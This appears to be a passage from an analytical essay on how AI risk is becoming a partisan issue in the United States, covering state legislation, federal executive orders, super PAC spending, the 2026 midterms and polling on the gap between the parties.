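The same study follows four cases of state AI regulation between 2019 and 2022. It proposes four triggers that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy field the issue becomes part of.

| Trigger | Example with support from both parties | Example that divided them |
|---|---|---|
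| Definition of the problem | Secret algorithms (Idaho, 2019) | Racial bias in insurance prices (Colorado, 2021) |
| Policy tool | Telling job applicants about AI and getting their consent (Illinois, 2019) | Reporting applicants' race to the state (Illinois, 2021) |
| Who takes part | Mostly academics (Colorado, 2022) | Insurers against civil rights and consumer groups (Colorado, 2021) |
| Existing policy field | Schools as well as policing (Colorado, 2022) | Insurance and consumer protection (Colorado, 2021) |

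Idaho's law covered software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The first version of the bill required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents said the bias was speculative, so the Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, dropped that requirement and argued only that the public should be able to see how the software worked. The legislature passed the revised bill unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers had helped draft it, because software that gets more defendants released without bail is bad for their business.

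In Colorado, a 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce asked legislators to reject or weaken it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later the state passed an arguably tougher bill restricting facial recognition in policing and schools. Six academics supported that bill, two witnesses opposed it, and some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for it.

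Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for the tactic behind such successes, attaching a new issue to whichever policy field has the most favorable politics. Merck did roughly the opposite when it took the question of requiring its HPV vaccine for school from health boards to legislatures.

The four triggers are a useful list, but the cases can't show which matters most, because the two Colorado bills differed in all four respects. The study also covers only bills that passed, so it can't show what stopped others. None of the laws dealt with AI risk itself.

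Opportunities for bipartisan agreement on AI narrowed after 2022, for three main reasons. AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions. AI developers' lobbying, scattered at first, became better organized. And legislators moved from mild measures, such as requiring companies to tell people when they use AI, to stronger rules. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was never real. Republicans could support a notice requirement because it seemed to signal approval of the technology at little cost to business, while Democrats could support it as a first step toward stricter rules.

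### The camps that formed before the parties did

The first bitter public dispute about AI risk was among researchers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers, who worked on biased algorithms and similar harms, objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage AI companies were already doing.

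Much of the dispute is factual. According to Bristow and colleagues, people in the catastrophe camp generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while people in the present-harms camp think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. To someone who thinks it unlikely, spending to prevent a takeover takes money from people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a loan or a job. Someone who expects uncontrollable AI may consider it futile to work on biased algorithms alone while the larger danger remains.

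The camps also distrusted each other's motives. Critics of the catastrophe camp described it as a narrow group of well-off, mostly white men who worried about extinction because little else could hurt them. They also suspected companies liked talk of dangerously powerful AI because it made their products sound impressive. People in the catastrophe camp complained that critics answered them with insults instead of counterarguments. Yet both camps thought technology companies didn't take responsibility seriously, and both supported many of the same policies.

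Neither camp belonged to a party, but the present-harms camp was closer to one. Its central concern, racial and other bias, had divided legislators in Colorado and Illinois. Catastrophic risk had no such history of dividing legislators. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, opposed it, Elon Musk supported it while campaigning for Donald Trump, and the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it.

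### Washington takes positions, 2023 to 2025

National party leaders began to take opposing positions over an executive order. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order also covered discrimination and workers' rights, so it put both camps' concerns into one Democratic document. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

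Republicans were much less united on whether states could regulate AI. Their 2025 tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and states that passed such laws would have lost some federal funding. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Meta and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios wanted the moratorium. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues note in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that opponents included 17 Republican governors.

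Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium threatened state laws that protect children online. She and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main defender in the Senate, agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. That deal collapsed during an all-night session, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Blackburn then joined the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in proposing to remove the moratorium, and the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

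The 99-1 vote against the moratorium overstates the agreement. Cruz himself voted with the majority once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. The lone dissenter, Thom Tillis, opposed Trump's wider bill. Senators were also voting on states' rights and consumer protection more than on AI risk. Cantwell's examples of what states could do, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, were fighting robocalls and deepfakes and making self-driving cars safe. A lopsided vote also doesn't guarantee lasting agreement. The Senate was unanimous about climate treaties in 1997, just before the parties' voters began to diverge on the issue.

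In December 2025 Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress. His executive order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and restricted broadband grants for states whose laws the administration disliked (Route Fifty, *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation*, 2025). The state laws that came before the order included California's recent SB 53 (Arroyo, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025), which makes large developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. The order met part of Blackburn's objection, since it said the planned national standard should leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety (Moore & Van Allen, *President Trump takes aim at state artificial intelligence regulation with limited exceptions*).

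Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order forced politicians to take sides. (Sanders is the data scientist Nathan Sanders, not Senator Bernie Sanders.) They wrote that it favored wealthy technology investors over the ordinary voters Trump claimed to represent, and that either party could win votes by opposing it. They also pointed to joint protests by progressives and Trump voters against data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI.

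Josh Hawley, a Missouri senator, is the best-known Republican to dissent from his party on AI risk itself. In September 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed that the government license advanced AI. Two years later they introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced systems to federal testing before release. The bill listed loss of control among the dangers to test for. Hawley has also attacked AI companies over lost jobs and over chatbots that befriend children, so his case against them doesn't depend on the risk of catastrophe. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported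 building it.

### Campaign money for and against regulation

AI companies and investors funded both sides of the 2026 campaign over regulation through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

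The two networks' biggest fight was inside the Democratic Party. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written a law on the safety of advanced AI, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not clearly gain an ally. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

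After that, the networks became more cautious. As of late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes this change to a backlash from both parties. According to Stan, the super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. That was less than the $140 million that Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent on advertisements against data centers.

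In the climate dispute, industry money mostly went to one side. AI companies are split, so politicians in both parties can find a rich ally whichever position they take, which may slow the parties' polarization. The split also gives voters reason to suspect everyone's motives. Strict rules may favor a company that can afford to comply over a small competitor, and opponents of regulation have accused Anthropic of wanting them for that reason.

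### The calls for a slowdown, September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the pace at which AI becomes more capable. He warned that people could lose control of AI systems or use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company and report incidents, whatever its competitors did. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that they shared his concerns. Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's public share offering until at least 2027 for safety reasons.

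Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins." On the Monday he added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT," according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). This was the clearest elite cue on AI risk he had yet given Republican voters, because he dismissed the danger as well as the proposed remedy.

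Other Republicans objected only to the remedy. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted companies to lead in making AI safer, and said the United States would lose the race with China if it rushed to regulate. Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if what they saw in their labs scared them, but to stop acting as though they needed permission. He also said they were partly worried about being sued. A Republican voter could accept Johnson's or Sacks's argument and still think AI might escape control.

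Sacks had a point that Anthropic didn't need permission to slow down. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind, which is why Amodei asked governments to act too. Johnson's argument about China was that a country that slows down alone may also fall behind, and Amodei's answer was international cooperation.

Later that month Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of Newsweek's reporting. On September 29 AI leaders signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence," which Trump called "morally binding," Newsroom America reported a few days later. A voluntary accord is a much softer tool than a law, and Republican state legislators had also preferred softer tools in 2021.

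On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would make superintelligence a crime, outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. A November article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Any such ban has this problem, because banning only finished superintelligence might come too late, while banning its precursors means drawing a line somewhere near existing products. By November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

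Most of Congress had not settled on a plan. Nix (2026) found in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* that lawmakers faced growing pressure to act but agreed on little.

### The midterms and data centers

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they took at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

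AI came up in most campaigns through the issue of data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements accusing Senator Jon Husted of giving $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires for a data center, and beat him. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on new data centers and unseated Governor Greg Abbott. The complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and tax breaks, and a voter who made them might never have thought about whether AI could escape human control.

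Janet Haven (2026), who directs the research institute Data & Society, argues in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* that a majority voted against the technology industry and for candidates who promised controls on AI. Hashim (2026) disagrees in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, arguing that AI played some part but decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

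Hashim's reading fits the results better. Voters were also angry about prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran, and most Republicans whom either AI network had supported in close races lost, including those backed by the network that wants stronger safeguards. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) points out that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication had records favorable to AI. But Republicans in Congress generally lean that way on data centers, so this doesn't show that such a record lost anyone a seat. Showing that would require comparing these members with Republicans in equally close races who had been more skeptical. The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think, though only about data centers.

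Democratic leaders nevertheless acted as though they had a mandate. Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake," and Markey joked that Democrats would need new forests to print all their subpoenas, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Within days, Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that incoming members were drafting bills. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a ban.

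The new majority can hold hearings and demand documents without Republican help, but it can't make law alone. Hashim estimated that Democrats might end up with 56 senators, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Hashim still predicted that a law on the most advanced models would pass in early 2027, and thought Trump might sign it.

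### What the sides call each other

The insults changed as the dispute moved from researchers to politicians.

| Date | Label | Who used it, and about whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2024 | "Fearmongering" | Present-harms camp, about warnings of catastrophe | Bristow and colleagues |
| By September 2024 | "Pet issues" | Some in the catastrophe camp, about present harms | Bristow and colleagues |
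| July 2025 | "Woke AI" | Cruz, about what he said left-wing groups wanted from state laws | Newser |
| August 2025 | "Doomer" | Sacks, about predictions that AI would rapidly improve itself | His post on X |
| September 2026 | "Negative forces" | Trump, about people raising the alarm | NPR |
| Fall 2026 | "Data Center Darline" | Annie Andrews, about Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom she defeated | Stan |
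| November 2026 | "AI accelerationism" | The journalist Casey Newton, about White House policy | Newsroom America |
| November 2026 | "Oligarchs" | Haven, about leaders of the technology industry | Haven |

"Doomer" is the most common insult for people who worry about AI risk, and it doesn't imply a party. Sacks was answering forecasts that came mostly from AI researchers. "Woke" and "oligarchs," by contrast, came from older political fights, and listeners can tell from them which side the speaker is on. "Accelerationist" is unusual because some people in Silicon Valley already called themselves that.

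### Which positions follow party

Data centers divide Congress by party more than any other AI question Newsweek examined. Newsweek scored members from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic) based on their votes and public statements. On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The party averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. On national security, which includes competition with China, both parties leaned toward building AI quickly, with Republicans at 4.4 and Democrats at 3.9.

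Close party averages are encouraging, but they can hide disagreement. A party split between Hawley's position and Cruz's could have the same average as a party of moderates. "Safety" can also mean anything from protecting children from chatbots to preventing an AI takeover.

Concern about catastrophic risk from AI no longer seems rare in Congress. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) found that 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress, counting both parties, had said something that took this risk seriously. An AI model did the first grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members, so the House figure is less reliable. One of the strongest statements came from Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the new Senate majority and who said that the most advanced models "pose risks for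 all of humanity today." If he wins, AI risk will have a prominent Democratic spokesman, which could help to get a bill through the Senate. It could also make Republicans more skeptical of AI risk, as Al Gore's prominence seems to have made them more skeptical of climate change.

The alliance between Republicans and technology investors may not last either. Haven expects the industry to court the Democrats now that they control Congress, and thinks the Democrats could give in, as both parties have before. Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars on the 2026 elections and got little for it. Less than two months before the vote, he had agreed with Amodei about the need to slow down.

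## Whether AI risk shows the marks of a polarized question

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats, but by 2026 Democrats worried more, and on some questions much more. The parties were still far closer together on AI than on climate change. How far apart they seem depends heavily on what pollsters ask.

### What the polls asked

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans were less than two points apart in October 2025 on whether AI is highly risky for society, and calls AI "not a polarized issue." Eleven months later, YouGov found a 24-point gap on whether AI's risks are very serious. The table below adds figures from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025); *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026); a YouGov survey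 about technology in general; *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026); and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

| Date of survey | Source | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop, for Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
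| October 2025 | Eom and colleagues | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 48.7% | 47.0% | 2 points |
| February–March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the country over ten years will be negative | 47% | 35% | 12 points |
| June 2026 | Roser, on Pew's survey | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
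| September 2026 | YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| September 2026 | Labow, for AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The polls in the table asked different questions, so the apparent split between the parties in little more than a year doesn't establish a trend. Among the same respondents in the Annenberg survey, the parties were 12 points apart on whether AI would be bad for the country, 20 points apart on whether it would be bad for the economy, and only 3 points apart on whether it would be good for medical research. YouGov's September figure also counts only people who called the risks very serious, and the parties can differ more on that measure than on the share who are at least a little worried.

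The samples also differ. Roser compares five surveys that recruited people at random and leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, because those can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, only 3% agreed. YouGov weights its sign-up panel to match the population, which helps, but its 24-point gap still deserves a little less confidence than the others.

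### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The national totals below come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026). The Republican figure for 2021 is approximate. It is based on Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), which reported that Republicans were then about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned.

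| Year | Democrats more concerned than excited | Republicans more concerned than excited | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | about 46% | 37% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | 52% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | 52% |

National concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023 because a 10-point rise among Democrats offset a 10-point fall among Republicans. Democrats are now more concerned by 7 points, which is a small gap, but in 2023 Republicans were more concerned by 13.

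Some of this could be sorting. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it may be able to check how many people changed their minds.

Of the poll questions asked repeatedly, YouGov's on whether AI might end humanity is the closest to AI risk itself. From 2023 to 2026, concern among liberals rose 19 points, while concern among conservatives stayed level. Republicans have become more comfortable with AI in daily life, but conservatives don't seem to have become less afraid of a catastrophe. This matters to anyone who hopes to keep the issue out of party politics, because it suggests that the gap has grown without conservatives rejecting the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe.

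Democrats have also become less confident than Republicans that the government will regulate AI effectively, reversing the earlier pattern. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in 2024 that it would. By February 2026, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats felt that way. The obvious explanation is that Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden, and people trust the government more when their own party runs it.

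A change of president doesn't so easily explain the shift in trust in companies. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats distrusted American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats. Axios reports a similar change in the Harris Poll's yearly ranking of company reputations. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, thinks people once saw big technology companies as progressive and that most AI companies have now shifted to the right.

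Anthropic is the exception, with a party gap of 1 point. Earlier in 2026 it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, but that quarrel hadn't made it a Democratic favorite by the time of the poll. The AI industry therefore doesn't yet have a single partisan image.

The parties are not moving apart on every repeated survey question. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Republicans were still the most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share who did fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group.

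### Danger, regulation and China

Most Americans think an AI catastrophe is possible, but far fewer think it is likely. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But in a poll described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), only 27% of voters called human extinction from AI likely. These results are consistent because people can worry about an outcome without expecting it.

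The parties differ more over regulating AI than over how dangerous it is. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Most of the other Republicans (39% of the total) said it had done about the right amount, and only 7% said too much, slightly fewer than the 9% of Democrats who said so. Being satisfied with the current level of regulation is very different from opposing regulation, so there is more room for compromise than the 24-point gap suggests.

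People's expectations of AI predicted their answers better than their party did. Among those who thought its impact would be very negative, 83% wanted more regulation, compared with 43% of those who thought it would be very positive. The survey doesn't adjust either factor for the other, and only 84 people were in the very positive group. Still, if the question were thoroughly polarized, we would expect party to be the better predictor.

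The fight in Washington over state AI laws hasn't noticeably divided voters by party either. In each party, 15% wanted the states to lead on regulation, and a third of the public had no opinion.

The harder test is whether people would accept a slowdown that might let China get ahead. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken just after Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but that question didn't mention a rival country. When Politico's pollsters asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, the public was divided, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

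The AP-NORC poll shows why the two results are compatible. About 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important goal for the government, with similar shares in both parties, according to Labow. But Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give competing with China the same importance. People can call both goals very important when they don't have to choose between them. A treaty that slowed AI development in both countries would avoid part of that choice, though voters would have to believe that China would comply.

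### The marks, one by one

One mark of a polarized question is a large party gap on a matter of fact, and AI risk shows this only weakly. Whether AI could end humanity is about as close to a factual question as these polls come. On that question, the gap is 9 points between the parties (for technology in general) and 17 between liberals and conservatives. By comparison, the party gap on whether warming has begun was 54 points in 2026. Being "concerned" is also partly a feeling, so some of the difference may reflect temperament or how people feel about the country's direction.

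The most serious hole in the record is the lack of evidence on whether the party gap widens with attention. Eom and colleagues found that the share of people who see AI as very risky was 48.3% among those with a high school education or less, 49.2% among those with some college, and 48.1% among college graduates. These similar shares don't rule out polarization, because they would also appear if education made Democrats more worried and Republicans less worried by the same amount. In the Annenberg survey, 81% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, so a difference in attention between the parties probably doesn't explain the gap. A pollster could easily check whether the gap widens with attention by publishing it separately for people who follow AI news closely and people who don't.

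Leaders visibly disagree about AI risk, which is one mark of a polarized question. Trump dismisses the danger, while Bernie Sanders calls for a ban. However, Republicans such as Josh Hawley have kept the division from being complete, and many voters haven't adopted their leaders' positions. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. By contrast, Republican voters have had decades to learn their party's position on climate.

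Voters also don't agree on which party handles AI better. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant advantage for the Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Polls disagree like this when many people are making up an answer on the spot.

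Partisanship does appear when a question names a politician. The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight subjects. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats said better and 68% of Republicans said worse. Each figure was that party's lowest on any of the eight subjects; on the economy they were 84% and 81%. They are still high for an issue on which voters had so little record to judge.

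Issue bundling has begun, but mostly on issues related to AI risk rather than on the risk itself. The clearest example is data centers, which 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed in their own area. YouGov's technology survey shows the same pattern in more detail.

| Concern about technology's effect on | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 75% | 39% | 36 points |
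| Economic inequality | 70% | 44% | 26 points |
| Discrimination | 70% | 44% | 26 points |
| Moral values | 63% | 75% | 12 points |
| The survival of the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 points |

The partisan gaps are widest on subjects the parties already disagreed about before ChatGPT. This fits what happened in state legislatures, where AI bills became partisan when they touched race or insurance. A speaker who presents AI risk together with water use and inequality is therefore tying it to the subjects that divide people most. But nobody seems to have checked whether a person's view of AI risk helps predict their view of abortion, as Kahan did for global warming.

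The evidence on contempt and social penalties comes from politicians and activists, who often insult each other. There are no good data on whether ordinary people lose friends over AI risk. Jain's poll suggests that most don't care enough for that to happen. In late May and early June 2026, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI that high. A belief held so casually is unlikely to be causing them much trouble at church or at work. The poll came before the September warnings and the midterm campaign, so the social stakes may have risen since.

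The last mark is a difference between what people believe and what they think scientists believe. Testing for it would require asking people both whether AI might escape human control and what most AI researchers think about that. If the parties differed on the first question but agreed on the second, AI risk would resemble evolution in this respect. No such result is available, and the second question has no simple right answer.

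AI risk in late 2026 looks like a question in the early stages of polarization. Leaders are divided, the gap in public opinion is moderate and fairly new, and the question has strong ties to other partisan issues. Nobody has measured whether the gap widens with attention or changes with survey wording about scientists, the two marks that would best show whether AI risk has become a test of identity.

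### Other countries

The American pattern is not universal. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Across the whole sample, political ideology was not significantly associated with support for regulating AI. People who thought AI was risky, or who knew more about it, supported regulation more.

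The researchers also showed people pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, and this preference was about the same on the left and the right. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, while in China the preference was too weak to be statistically significant. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the Chinese preferred national ones, which is discouraging for anyone hoping for a treaty between the two countries.

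This study is good evidence that a left-right divide over AI is not inevitable. It is weaker evidence about the United States, because the analysis of ideology pools seven countries, so the other respondents could mask a divide among the 2,012 Americans. The survey also asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not about systems escaping human control.

Ideology does affect whom people trust to regulate AI. In a 2025 Pew survey summarized by IT-Online, people on the right, and European supporters of right-wing populist parties, were more willing to trust the United States. This probably reflects opinions about the United States under Trump more than opinions about AI. In March 2025, 54% of American Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and only 36% trusted their own country, according to Anderson and Bishop.

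Americans are also unusually worried about AI. In a survey of 25 countries in the spring of 2025, Pew Research Center found that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about it, compared with half of Americans that June. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes a later survey of 37 countries in which concern was especially widespread in rich countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the United States and Canada were the most negative in another international poll, in which many people described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. So far, Americans stand out more for how many of them worry about AI than for how divided they are over it, whereas their division set them apart on climate.

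### No consensus to reject

Scientists strongly agreed about evolution, human-caused warming and the safety of childhood vaccines while the public argued, but they have no such agreement about AI risk. The largest survey of AI researchers, by Grace and colleagues in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. These numbers are alarming for any technology, but they don't show a scientific consensus.

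A smaller survey by Severin Field (2025) suggests why researchers disagree. The 111 AI experts surveyed fell roughly into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that might become uncontrollable. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence," the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off, and the least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They may not have looked at the arguments, but it is equally possible that people who already worry are more likely to read them.

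Experts can also be more hopeful than the public. When Pew surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Many of the experts work in the industry, and the question was about AI in general. Climate scientists have spent decades trying to persuade the public to worry more, but the public was more worried about AI than many of the people who build it. All three surveys are at least a year and a half old, and AI has improved so much since then that researchers might well answer differently now.

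Because experts disagree about AI risk, even a large gap between the parties wouldn't show that either was resisting evidence. A Republican who denies that the planet is warming is rejecting a scientific finding, but one who thinks an AI takeover very unlikely agrees with many AI researchers and may simply have heard more from them.

Disagreement among experts could also make polarization easier. Opponents of climate action had to rely on a small number of contrarian scientists, but each party could find plenty of sincere and well-qualified experts on its side of the AI question. And because the disagreement is partly about systems that nobody has built yet, evidence that would settle it may come late.

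### Religion, industry, experience and speed

Unlike the theory of evolution, a forecast that AI will escape control does not contradict any widely held religious teaching. Religious and moral objections might instead make conservatives more wary of AI. Republicans worry more than Democrats about technology's effect on moral values. Eom and colleagues found that 59% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. About 29% agreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI at all. These figures are for the country as a whole, and it is still unclear how much of the concern is religious.

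The role of industry is different too, because the heads of several leading AI companies are among the most prominent people warning the public about AI. Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are, but they also distrust AI companies more, so a Democrat could easily decide that the warning is a sales pitch.

People have more direct experience of AI than of the global climate. In the Annenberg survey, 25% of Republicans and 22% of Democrats used AI almost every day, while 12% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats had not used it in the past month. Such experience might make people's opinions less dependent on their party. But a helpful chatbot is not evidence about whether a much more powerful system would stay under control.

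Jobs are where experience is likely to matter first. Jain found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two that had been most exposed to AI. In the Annenberg survey, 37% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about losing their job or hours to AI, so even this experience may not feel the same in both parties. (More of the Republicans weren't working.)

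The age pattern is also different for AI. Younger people's views gave some reason to expect the gaps on evolution and climate to shrink, but young people are the most alarmed about AI. Eom and colleagues found that 57% of people aged 18 to 25 thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those 65 and over. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% to 47% in two years. Since young voters lean Democratic, age may explain some of the party gap.

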